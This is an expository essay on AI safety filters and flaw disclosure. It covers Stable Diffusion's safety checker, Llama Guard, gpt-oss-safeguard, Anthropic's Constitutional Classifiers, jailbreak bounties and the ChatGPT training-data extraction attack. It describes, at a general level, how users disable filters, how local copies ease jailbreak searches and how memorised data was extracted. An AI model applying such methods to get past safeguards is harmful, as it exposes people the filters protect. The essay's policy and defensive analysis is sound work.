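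Secrecy can also hide censorship. Someone could reuse the same design to block a political subject, and users would see only black squares. Rando and colleagues raised this risk but found no sign of such blocking in Stable Diffusion. They could check only because the vectors were on their own computer. OpenAI had described DALL·E's filter in general terms without saying exactly which concepts it blocked, and outsiders had no file to examine.

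### Five recommendations

Rando and colleagues took five recommendations from computer security, and meant them for hosted and open-weight models alike.

They want developers to document safety measures openly, so that others can understand and improve them and adapt them to their own products. Stable Diffusion's filter is a good argument for this, since the missing information was easy to provide and its absence misled people. The documentation has hardly improved. A 2026 copy of CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* still has "More information needed" under training data, test results and contact.

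They also want a public, regularly updated account of each measure's limitations and known failures, similar to the CVE catalogue of software flaws. A CVE entry is most useful when users can install a fixed version, and a filter that misjudges pictures of one politician may not be fixed for a long time. Even without a fix, app developers could learn from an entry to expect wrong blocks, and users whose pictures of dolphins were blocked could learn that the filter was at fault.

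Teams that release popular models should have a formal security policy and a contact for people who find flaws. Stability AI now has an address for reporting misuse, according to its *Stable Safety*. This is useful, but a team set up to suspend accounts may not be able to do much with a report that a filter ignores a whole category of images.

Rando and colleagues also list staged release, although they admit that users dislike it, and they use Stable Diffusion as a warning. Researchers with early access could have discovered in twelve days that the filter ignored violence, since that took only a few trial images, but they would have needed the filter from the start. Testing a model without its safeguards can show what the safeguards need to do, but the developer then needs another stage to find out whether they do it. Hugging Face's *Ethical guidelines for developing the Diffusers library*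 (2023) later listed staged release, with restricted access to the files, among its safety mechanisms for "particularly sensitive situations".

Finally, Rando and colleagues recommend building safety into the model from the start, mainly by choosing the training images carefully. The developers acknowledge in their description of the model that the training data contained adult material. Rando and colleagues expect that removing such material would work much better than any filter on the output. They did not test this, and the evidence on removing hazardous material from training data came later.

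These recommendations would have helped people who wanted a safe product, but most would have done little about someone who had downloaded the model to make pornography of a celebrity. Only different training data and a longer restricted stage would have affected what that person could do, and the restricted stage would have helped only as long as the file didn't leak.

### Who can turn the filter off

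Because the filter ran on the user's own computer, the user could turn it off with only a small edit to the script that Esser had merged it into. Boykis notes that people who download the model without Hugging Face's software get no filter.

Hugging Face's software soon made editing unnecessary. In *Lesson 9 official topic*, a forum thread for a programming course, a participant explained that one setting disables the filter. The participant asked others to use it only for learning and research, and warned that using it in anything public-facing might breach the model's licence. Packt's textbook also teaches readers how to turn the filter off while testing, because of the false alarms.

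Stability AI had not really promised anything stronger. It said in its release announcement that the filter removes images that "may not be desired by the model user", and that users could readily adjust its settings. This is like the safe-search option in a search engine, which protects people from results they don't want. Such a filter is reasonable to offer, since many people never change a default setting and some actively want the protection. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, users discuss how to add the filter to a later version of the model.

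Black Forest Labs (2026), which also publishes the weights of image models, supplies filters with the models, and its licence requires people to use the filters. This gives the company grounds to act against a business that removes a filter. The requirement is much less useful against an anonymous person, because the company would first have to find that person.

An exchange on Hugging Face illustrates why it matters who controls the computer. In *Safety checker is way too sensitive* (Krebzonide), a user complained that an image generator hosted on the site kept blocking harmless pictures, and proposed a button to disable its safety checker. The operators refused because the model sometimes produced explicit images without it. By then the user had already copied the generator and was running the copy with the checker off, so the operators could enforce their decision only on their own page.

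A filter released with a model's weights works only for people who choose to keep it. Those people benefit most from knowing what it covers, and anyone who would abuse that knowledge can delete the filter instead, so a developer seems to gain little by keeping its contents secret. Stability AI now applies its prompt and output filters in its hosted services, where an attacker has to get past them. The case for hiding some of their contents is therefore stronger.

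## Open and closed safety filters since 2023: what should be published

Stable Diffusion's filter compared each picture with 17 stored vectors, so outsiders who recovered the words behind the vectors understood most of what it did. Since 2023, several developers have instead used language models to classify whether a conversation breaks a policy. These filters can handle subtler cases, but nobody can write out the exact rule they follow, because it is encoded in a very large number of learned weights.

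Developers disagree about how much of their safety filters to publish. Meta and OpenAI have released complete filters for anyone to download. Anthropic has explained how it trains its filters and has paid people to attack them, but it has not released the weights.

### Filters that anyone can download

Meta published its filter, Llama Guard, in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) criticize the moderation services already available to developers because each enforced one fixed policy, ran only on its owner's servers, and did not distinguish a user's request from a chatbot's answer.

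Llama Guard takes its instructions as ordinary text. A developer who wants a verdict sends it four things:

1. a numbered list of forbidden categories, with a description of what is and isn't acceptable in each
2. an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's answers
3. the conversation
4. the form that the verdict should take

The filter outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line with the codes of the violated categories. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning. The developer can also read the probability the filter assigned to "unsafe" and choose how high it must be before the software blocks anything.

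Meta's staff labelled 13,997 pairs of requests and answers to train and test the filter, using six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Inan and colleagues wanted the filter to apply whatever list of categories it was given rather than memorise this one, so in some training examples they deleted the category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe". A developer can write a different policy into the instructions without retraining the filter.

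Inan and colleagues reported that Llama Guard matched or beat existing moderation tools on two public test sets. In Meta's in-house test of a later version, Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA reproduces, the filter improved on Llama Guard 3 but still missed 31% of unsafe answers in English and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones.

OpenAI followed in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, which it made by fine-tuning its open-weight gpt-oss models. The developer supplies a policy and some content, and the filter writes out its reasoning and then a conclusion. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. A traditional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled posts, so the forum would need to retrain it after every policy change, whereas with gpt-oss-safeguard it can edit the written policy instead. Moderators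 can use the written reasoning to help check a verdict, although OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

On OpenAI's internal test, the larger of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. Safety Reasoner, the private OpenAI tool they are modelled on, scored 52.2%. The scores are low partly because the test presents several policies at once and counts a result as correct only if the filter is right about all of them. For example, a filter that was right about each of five policies 86% of the time would score only about 47% if its errors were independent.

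Both models did better on two public test sets, with F1 scores between 79% and 83%. (F1 combines the share of harmful content that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and takes a lot of computing power to run on everything. In its own products, OpenAI uses small filters to select what Safety Reasoner examines. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of the computing in some recent launches.

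### A published method and private weights

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. They cover a much narrower subject than Llama Guard, namely help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company makes them:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted topics.
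2. A language model without refusal training writes a large number of requests and answers on both kinds of topic.
3. Other software translates and rewords these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes two language models on the results. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer while the main model is still writing it, and can stop it partway.

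The permitted topics teach the filter what not to block. Anthropic's 2025 announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Sharma and colleagues published the training method with its mathematics, practical advice for reproducing it, and a complete constitution on chemical weapons. The constitution identifies the chemicals by citing the public schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its list of harmless topics is much longer and includes soap, fireworks and photosynthesis. They did not publish the weights, and they "omit certain details to preserve system security".

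Anthropic probably has a commercial reason as well. It made these filters by fine-tuning Claude models that it sells, so publishing a filter's weights would mean publishing a modified Claude. Meta and OpenAI started from models whose weights were already public, so they gave away much less by publishing their filters.

### Paying people to attack the filter

Anthropic tested a prototype through an invitation-only bounty that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and gave them ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model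 would give.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and Anthropic paid $95,000 for partial successes. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on the company's website. A filter this strict will stop many attacks just by refusing so many requests, so the result was weak evidence of how well a usable filter would work.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It used 23.7% more compute. In an automated test, it cut the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86% to 4.4%.

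In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a filtered version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and held more than 300,000 exchanges with it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It pointed out that an automatic grader had given participants more feedback than a real attacker would get, and that it had deliberately left the filter unchanged all week. However, a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week.

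Willison was disappointed that the earlier bounty had aimed at a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose that aim because a novice would need reliable help with many steps. They illustrate this with a process of 50 steps, each of which a novice completes 95% of the time with an unprotected model. The chance of completing all of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. From the results of the best bounty participant, they assume that an attacker facing the filter gets full detail on 60% of steps and partial detail, which works half the time, on the rest:

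0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of completing 50 steps is now 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the model is very simple and that real people can ask again when a step fails. Willison's objection also still applies to anyone who already knows 49 of the steps.

The bounty moved to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The filter's design kept changing, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions, counting a weakness as serious if one attack succeeds on more than five of eight questions.

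| Version | Computing cost, with the earlier system as 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system: separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads each answer together with its request | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small filter that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
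| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a larger filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last version needed little computation because the probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations.

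The saving is large and easy to measure, but the gain in security is less certain, even after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the last version. Participants found only one serious weakness, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 28 per million attempts, worse than the 19 per million measured for the earlier system. They found no universal jailbreak for the version with the small filter, but experts outside the bounty later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

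The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but when they tested the earlier design themselves, its rate was only 0.073%.

### The case for publishing

A bounty lets outsiders send requests to a filter and see how it responds. Someone who has the weights can also measure its errors on their own data, for instance in a language or profession that the developer never tested, and examine how it classifies requests. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an AI developer that publishes some of its models, argues that researchers needed open weights to discover how shallow refusal training is. They probably need open weights to discover the weaknesses of filters too. Basdevant and colleagues add that auditors and regulators need their own tools to assess large AI systems. Without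 them, a regulator would have to trust the figures in the table.

Publishing a filter also helps developers who can't afford to build one. A school and a hospital need different rules, and either could write its own for Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI prepared the release of gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, a non-profit with $27 million that shares safety tools with smaller platforms. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up ROOST, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Nobody outside Anthropic can adapt its filters, although a well-funded team could follow the published method and train its own.

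Secrecy can also conceal what a filter misses, such as the violence that Stable Diffusion's filter let through, or what it blocks for political reasons. Users of a hosted filter can test whether it refuses a subject, but they can't test every subject. If the policy is published, they can at least check whether the filter follows it.

Finally, some details of a filter are too easy to guess to be worth keeping secret. Rando and colleagues showed this with Stable Diffusion's hidden words, and the categories of a weapons filter are just as guessable. Anthropic published its constitution on chemical weapons shortly before the public demonstration on the same subject. Participants could read the constitution, but they still took more than five days to get through all eight questions.

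### The case for holding back

Replacing a filter whose weights have leaked is harder than changing a leaked password, because the developer has to train a new filter, which may make many of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that two ordinary filters trained on similar data agreed more with each other than either did with the probe in how they ranked jailbreak attempts. This suggests that attackers could use one filter's errors as a guide to its successor's, so publishing even a retired filter would carry some risk.

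Full access also makes errors easier to find. Every attempt on a hosted filter takes time and leaves a record, and the developer can close the attacker's account. A program running a local copy could make 300,000 attempts unattended without anyone else knowing. It could also record the filter's exact score each time, which shows whether an attempt came close to passing. The filter would then be much easier to get past, but the attacker would still have to get an answer from the hosted model and work out whether it was correct.

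Developers can't recall copies of a filter they have published. A site that downloaded Llama Guard in 2023 keeps that version until someone updates it. People who install a filter usually have a reason to update it, as Drupal site owners do, but attackers can still practise on the old version and then look for sites that haven't replaced it.

Lists of forbidden terms can do harm. A list of slurs is unpleasant to read, and a detailed list of the most important steps in making a weapon could help someone make one. Anthropic's constitution largely avoids this problem by naming broad activities and citing a public treaty.

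### Does a filter have a key?

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system to depend on keeping its key secret, but a learned filter has no obvious key.

The filter's weights are the obvious equivalent of a cipher's key, since Anthropic keeps them secret. But each of a filter's decisions reveals a little about what it blocks, whereas watching a good cipher in use reveals practically nothing about its key. Attackers also don't need the weights to get past a filter, as the four participants who completed Anthropic's demonstration showed.

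A developer's policy for gpt-oss-safeguard looks more like a key because it is short, easy to change and possible to keep private. But an attacker can guess most of it, as with Stable Diffusion's hidden words, because any sensible policy against helping people make weapons will forbid roughly the same things.

Kerckhoffs's principle therefore doesn't make it safe to publish a learned filter in full. A good cipher stays secure after publication because nobody knows a practical way to find the key, but publishing a filter makes its existing mistakes easier to find. Withholding the weights is reasonable, but it only slows attackers down, much as an embargo does. The delay is useful if the developer uses it to watch for attacks and retrain the filter.

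Part of the principle still applies. Designers should assume that attackers know whatever is easy to guess or likely to leak, including a filter's policy, categories and general architecture. Anthropic made this assumption when it described its system to the bounty participants. If a filter would fail as soon as people learned that a second filter checks the answers, secrecy would not protect it for long.

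### What to publish, item by item

**Policy.** Ordinary users gain most from a published policy, because they can see what a service forbids before it refuses them and can object if the rules seem unfair. Attackers learn little from general rules, but they might learn more from examples that show exactly where an acceptable chemistry lesson becomes a dangerous one. On hazardous subjects, a developer can therefore reasonably publish the rules and keep the borderline examples private.

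**Categories.** A filter's categories list the subjects it covers, without the policy's detail on what is allowed within each. App developers need this list to know which subjects they must cover some other way. A shared list also makes filters easier to compare, which Inan and colleagues found hard when each filter used its own. According to Mozilla.ai's page on *Llama Guard*, Llama Guard 3 uses 14 categories from MLCommons, an industry group that sets AI benchmarks. Meta hopes other developers will adopt them, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Publishing the list gives attackers almost nothing, because they could work it out with a few requests.

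Publishing a filter's architecture, or how its parts fit together, helps researchers and rival developers. For example, Anthropic's idea of checking an answer together with the request that prompted it could improve other companies' filters. Attackers also learn what they have to get past, but the bounty suggests that this knowledge alone doesn't help them much.

**Error rates.** Anyone choosing a filter needs to know how often it is wrong, although two percentages can mislead. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones:

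| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 harmless requests | 99 | 9,801 |

The filter blocks 194 requests, and slightly more than half of them are harmless. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, the filter would catch about 10 and wrongly block about 100, so about 91% of its blocks would be mistakes, even though the filter is equally accurate in both cases. Users therefore also need to know how common harmful requests are. The developer of a hosted service can estimate this, but someone who downloads the filter has to find out.

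With Llama Guard 4's English figures, a filter checking 10,000 items, 1% of them harmful, would catch 69 harmful items, miss 31 and wrongly flag 1,089 harmless ones. Anthropic's 2026 filter refused about five requests in 10,000, but it screens only for help with weapons, so its low refusal rate doesn't make it a better choice for a children's website.

The rates also don't show which requests the filter gets wrong. The five missed requests might all concern one subject, and nearly all of the 99 wrongly blocked might come from chemists. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions. The rates don't measure how well the filter resists repeated attempts, either. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who makes 14 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Developers should therefore publish error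 rates by subject and language, along with the results of tests in which people repeatedly tried to get past the filter.

App developers benefit from knowing how a filter fails, for example that it is weak in a certain language or often mistakes chemistry homework for a dangerous request. The public needs only a description of the weakness, so coordinated disclosure can withhold the exact wording that gets through, which would help attackers. This suits hosted filters, because the filter's developer can repair them before publishing anything. For a downloadable filter, even a general description may help attackers target sites that haven't updated, but without one those sites have little reason to update.

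People who run their own filter need to see and change its threshold, because a bank and a poetry forum will accept different numbers of false alarms. The threshold means very little to users of a hosted filter. Instead of the thresholds, Cunningham and colleagues reported the target they had set for several of their filters, which was to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Other researchers can compare their own filters against that target, and it gives attackers little practical help.

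**Training data.** Publishing a summary of the training data provides much of the benefit at little risk. Inan and colleagues list how many examples they had in each category, and only 89 of the 13,997 requests concerned self-harm, so anyone building an app for teenagers has good reason to test the filter on this subject. Publishing the full data would help people train a better filter, but for a weapons filter it would also release the detailed answers that the filter exists to block.

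Publishing a filter's weights lets small developers run and adapt it, and lets researchers examine it properly. It also gives attackers a copy to practise on, which helps them against every service that uses the same filter. Publication seems right for general filters such as Llama Guard, because many sites need one and a single mistake usually does limited harm. The case is weaker for a weapons filter, because it has fewer potential users and one reliable way past it could lead to a great deal of damage. Even so, withholding it would keep it from companies that host open-weight models, which could use it too.

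Developers can give a filter's weights to selected outsiders instead of publishing them. Thinking Machines recommends letting vetted safety researchers study a model's internals, and the same could work for a filter. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have already tested versions of Anthropic's system by attacking them. But to examine all of the 2026 version, they would need more than the filter's weights, because its probe works only on the activations of the Claude model it protects.

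## The ChatGPT training-data leak of 2023: reporting a flaw in a model

Anthropic invited people to attack its filters, but outsiders also find flaws that nobody asked them to look for. On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on attacks for an unrelated paper when he noticed that OpenAI's ChatGPT gave very strange answers to one simple kind of request. He and his colleagues later found that some of the output was text the model had memorised in training, including real people's email addresses and phone numbers. They told OpenAI, waited 90 days and published, much as they would have with a flaw in ordinary software.

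### What ChatGPT gave away

Language models store some passages word for word as they learn to predict text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found memorised text in the output of every model they tested. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to hold conversations, at first seemed close to an exception, because only 0.02% of its output under the usual attacks matched known web text. The unusual request made the model stop responding like a chatbot and produce text more like a random web page. Much of this output was nonsense, but a small part was an exact copy of training data.

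OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers couldn't check the passages against it. Instead, they assembled nine terabytes of public web text and counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row matched (a token is a word or part of a word). To set a threshold that would rule out chance matches, they compared news articles with older web text. Apart from quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

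For $200 in usage fees, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. About 17% of the 15,000 outputs they checked contained personal details that the model had memorised.

The total amount of text that ChatGPT had memorised is harder to estimate. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release N fish, later catch K fish, and count the number L that carry a mark. Their estimate is NK/L, so if they mark 100 fish and find marks on 10 of the 50 in the second catch, the lake holds about 500. The method assumes that all fish are equally easy to catch, but a model outputs some memorised passages far more readily than others, which makes the estimate too low. Nasr and colleagues used a different statistic, which gave a minimum of 1.5 million passages of 50 tokens. By comparison with an open model,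 they guessed that the true figure was in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, which is a very large extrapolation from 10,000 examples.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem. The researchers gave ChatGPT the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and asked for the rest. It completed 3.5% of them correctly, while a closely related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75%. A tester who could only talk to the chatbot would have had good reason to think it did not leak its training data.

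### From discovery to publication

The researchers published their own account of the disclosure, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, alongside the paper.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 July | Nasr notices the strange answers |
| 31 July | A first analysis shows that some of the output matches a public collection of web text |
| Early August | Other people discover the same trick independently, without realising where the text comes from |
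| 30 August | The researchers send OpenAI a draft of their paper |
| 28 November | They publish, 90 days later |

They also sent early drafts to the makers of the downloadable models they had studied, including LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral.

At least one of the people who found the trick in August posted about it online, so it was public before OpenAI received the report. The embargo could keep secret only what the trick revealed, and it seems to have done that. The software disclosure procedure otherwise suited the case well. OpenAI worked with the researchers on a fix and could apply it directly to its hosted service.

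### A blocked request and an unrepaired model

OpenAI could stop this attack by training the model to decline such requests or by filtering them out. The researchers call that patching an exploit. The underlying vulnerability is that the model has memorised private text and can stop behaving like the chatbot it was trained to be, and somebody might trigger the same lapse with a completely different request. Their tests also suggest that later training doesn't erase what a model memorised during its initial training.

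Even the patch may have been incomplete. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports that the attack still had an effect on a version of the model that Microsoft offered through its Azure cloud service. This was one reporter's test, carried out after publication, but it is a reminder that more than one company can host the same model.

A software advisory normally names a version in which the flaw is fixed. OpenAI probably couldn't have offered one without training a new model. So when the researchers published the flaw after 90 days, OpenAI had mitigated the known exploit, but the cause remained. Project Zero counts the flaws fixed within its deadline, and it isn't obvious how this one would be counted.

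### When behaviour counts as a flaw

A user who asks for Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" wants the model to have memorised it, but the same ability becomes a flaw when the text is a stranger's phone number. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition sensibly covers far more than software bugs, but people can argue for a long time about an implicit policy.

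Such an argument had large consequences in June 2026, when access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was cut off at the US government's insistence, days after its launch, because of an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Programmers pay for that service, but attackers also need to find flaws before they can exploit them. Anthropic had an interest in calling the finding minor. It has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared standard for judging jailbreaks, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. Such a standard could give companies and governments common criteria even when they disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed scale for cyber jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4 and is based partly on how much capability a jailbreak adds and how widely, IT Brief New Zealand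 reports.

Models also respond differently to the same request at different times, so a finder can't always reproduce a fault. OpenAI's public bounty for safety flaws requires an attack that hijacks an agent (a model that takes actions for its user) to work at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). That threshold is practical for deciding whom to pay, but it is too strict as a measure of danger, because an attacker who can try a hundred times needs a much lower success rate.

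### One flaw in many companies' models

As far as Nasr and colleagues could tell, their attack worked on no other commercial model, which kept the embargo simple. But many jailbreaks work on several companies' models. If a researcher reports one to a single developer and later publishes it, the other developers' users are exposed without warning. CERT/CC can coordinate reports of flaws in ordinary software, but someone who finds a flaw in AI models mostly has to contact every developer alone. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

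In March 2025 more than 30 researchers proposed a better arrangement in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Some of them had worked on the ChatGPT leak, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) summarises what they asked for:

1. Finders should use a standard flaw report and follow good-faith rules, such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy.
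2. Developers should run disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts.
3. A disclosure coordination centre should pass reports to every affected company and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers have done about them.

The protection against losing an account has no close equivalent for someone who tests software on their own computer. A researcher studying a hosted model needs access to continue, and the developer could withdraw it because the researcher sent requests that the study required.

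*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how the centre could route the reports it receives. Each report would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags relevant to them. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", for example, and a government agency to everything that affects cybersecurity.

Longpre and colleagues then surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Most systems recorded the model's name but had no standard place for its version or for how the finder had accessed it, whether through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. The Azure test shows why developers want this information.

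Their own tool, FLARE-AI, has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and produces one report that the finder can send to several organisations. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report that a model produces them, so the tool does not accept such images and directs the finder to the authorities. When FLARE-AI opened in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it.

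Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports centrally. That would be harder for a full coordination centre, which has to keep each report while the developers are working on it.

### Reporting a skill to the people it threatens

Suppose the finder discovers that a model is unexpectedly good at designing pathogens. The developer can restrict the model, but hospitals, laboratories and governments may also need to prepare. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a reporting system for this situation. ("Dual-use" here means that people could use the same capability to protect others or to harm them.)

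Developers and other finders would send evidence to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to groups of "defender" agencies, each responsible for one kind of risk, and give them as much time as possible before the information became public. If the model could attack software, for instance, the government and the developer might use it first to find weaknesses in power or water systems.

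O'Brien and colleagues' other example is an improvement to an open-source biological design tool that makes it noticeably better at designing pathogens. Nobody can withdraw the tool, so the government would track progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures. These serve in place of a patch, but they might take years. A 90-day embargo would make little difference unless defenders already had something they could do in that time.

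The proposal is attractive because it sends the warning to people who can act on it. But it depends on developers reporting bad news about their own products, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers have several reasons not to.

### Universal jailbreaks and silence

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that people who find a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards on most harmful requests, often have no good way to report it. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, with evidence that a jailbreak had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. He finds that companies listen to his organisation but dispute how serious its findings are and decide alone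 when to act.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern biological and similar weapons, but the finder first has to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's agreement forbids disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without the company's consent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* puts all prompts, answers and findings under an NDA. Unlike an embargo, these agreements apparently have no end date. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

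Barton-Cooper and Gleave want four changes from developers now:

- NDAs should still cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period, and tell governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish the criteria by which they grade jailbreaks, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Reporting programmes should stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm.
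- Developers should regularly share jailbreaks and defences with one another.

They would eventually like an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them, alert all affected companies at once and publish how quickly each company responds.

Permission to warn other developers seems the easiest of these to justify, since it would reveal nothing to the public. Keeping the full prompt secret even after a fix goes further than Project Zero does with software, but the ChatGPT leak suggests a reason to do it. If the fix blocks only one form of a request, the exact wording gives attackers a good starting point for finding another that works.

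Google says that repairing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines and that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true, because blocking a class of attacks is quicker than removing the weakness behind it. But a slow repair is a poor reason to refuse a report. OpenAI couldn't remove the memorised training data from ChatGPT in 90 days either, and its users were still better off because the company knew about the flaw.

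### Who accepts what in late 2026

Most large developers accept reports of ordinary security flaws, but their arrangements for reporting flaws in model behaviour vary widely. The table relies mainly on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 account and the survey by Longpre and colleagues.

| Developer | Security flaws | Jailbreaks and other harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public bounty | Public bounty for safety flaws such as hijacked agents, with jailbreaks generally excluded; biology bounty by application, under an NDA |
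| Anthropic | Public reporting route | Weapons bounty by application, under an NDA; unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, open to anyone without an NDA |
| Google | Public bounty, which includes some attacks made through prompts | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product |
| Meta | Excludes jailbreaks from its security programme | No dedicated route |
| SpaceXAI | Bounty | An email address |

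OpenAI opened its public safety bounty in March (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily searchable information don't qualify, but OpenAI may still pay for a flaw that could directly harm users if the finder suggests a workable fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI's biology bounty offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all five of its test questions. In November, OpenAI raised its top reward for an exceptional security flaw to $172,000, nearly seven times the biology reward (Pogorelec, 2026).

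Anthropic's channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 comes closest to coordinated disclosure. People who find a jailbreak may publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may also report it to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the channel because the government intervened. Their reason is that Anthropic's weapons bounty remains closed, even though the possible harm there is at least as great.

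Safe harbour, a developer's promise not to sue security researchers, is the least certain part. Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and the promise may not apply if the security programme excludes jailbreaks. People accepted into a company's bounty programme have permission to test, but others have to read the terms carefully and may still not know whether they are protected.

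### Reporting a flaw in weights that anyone can copy

The makers of LLaMA and Falcon couldn't repair copies that had already been downloaded, but telling them about the flaw was still worthwhile because they were likely to train another model. The researchers also found that removing duplicate text from the training data, which the makers of the open Pythia models had already tried, reduced memorisation only slightly. Developers benefit from knowing this before they spend millions on their next version.

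Companies that run open-weight models for customers can act sooner if they know which requests trigger the flaw, because they can filter those requests for every customer, as OpenAI could for ChatGPT. Organisations that run their own copy can also add a filter, switch to a newer model, or decide not to train theirs on confidential records.

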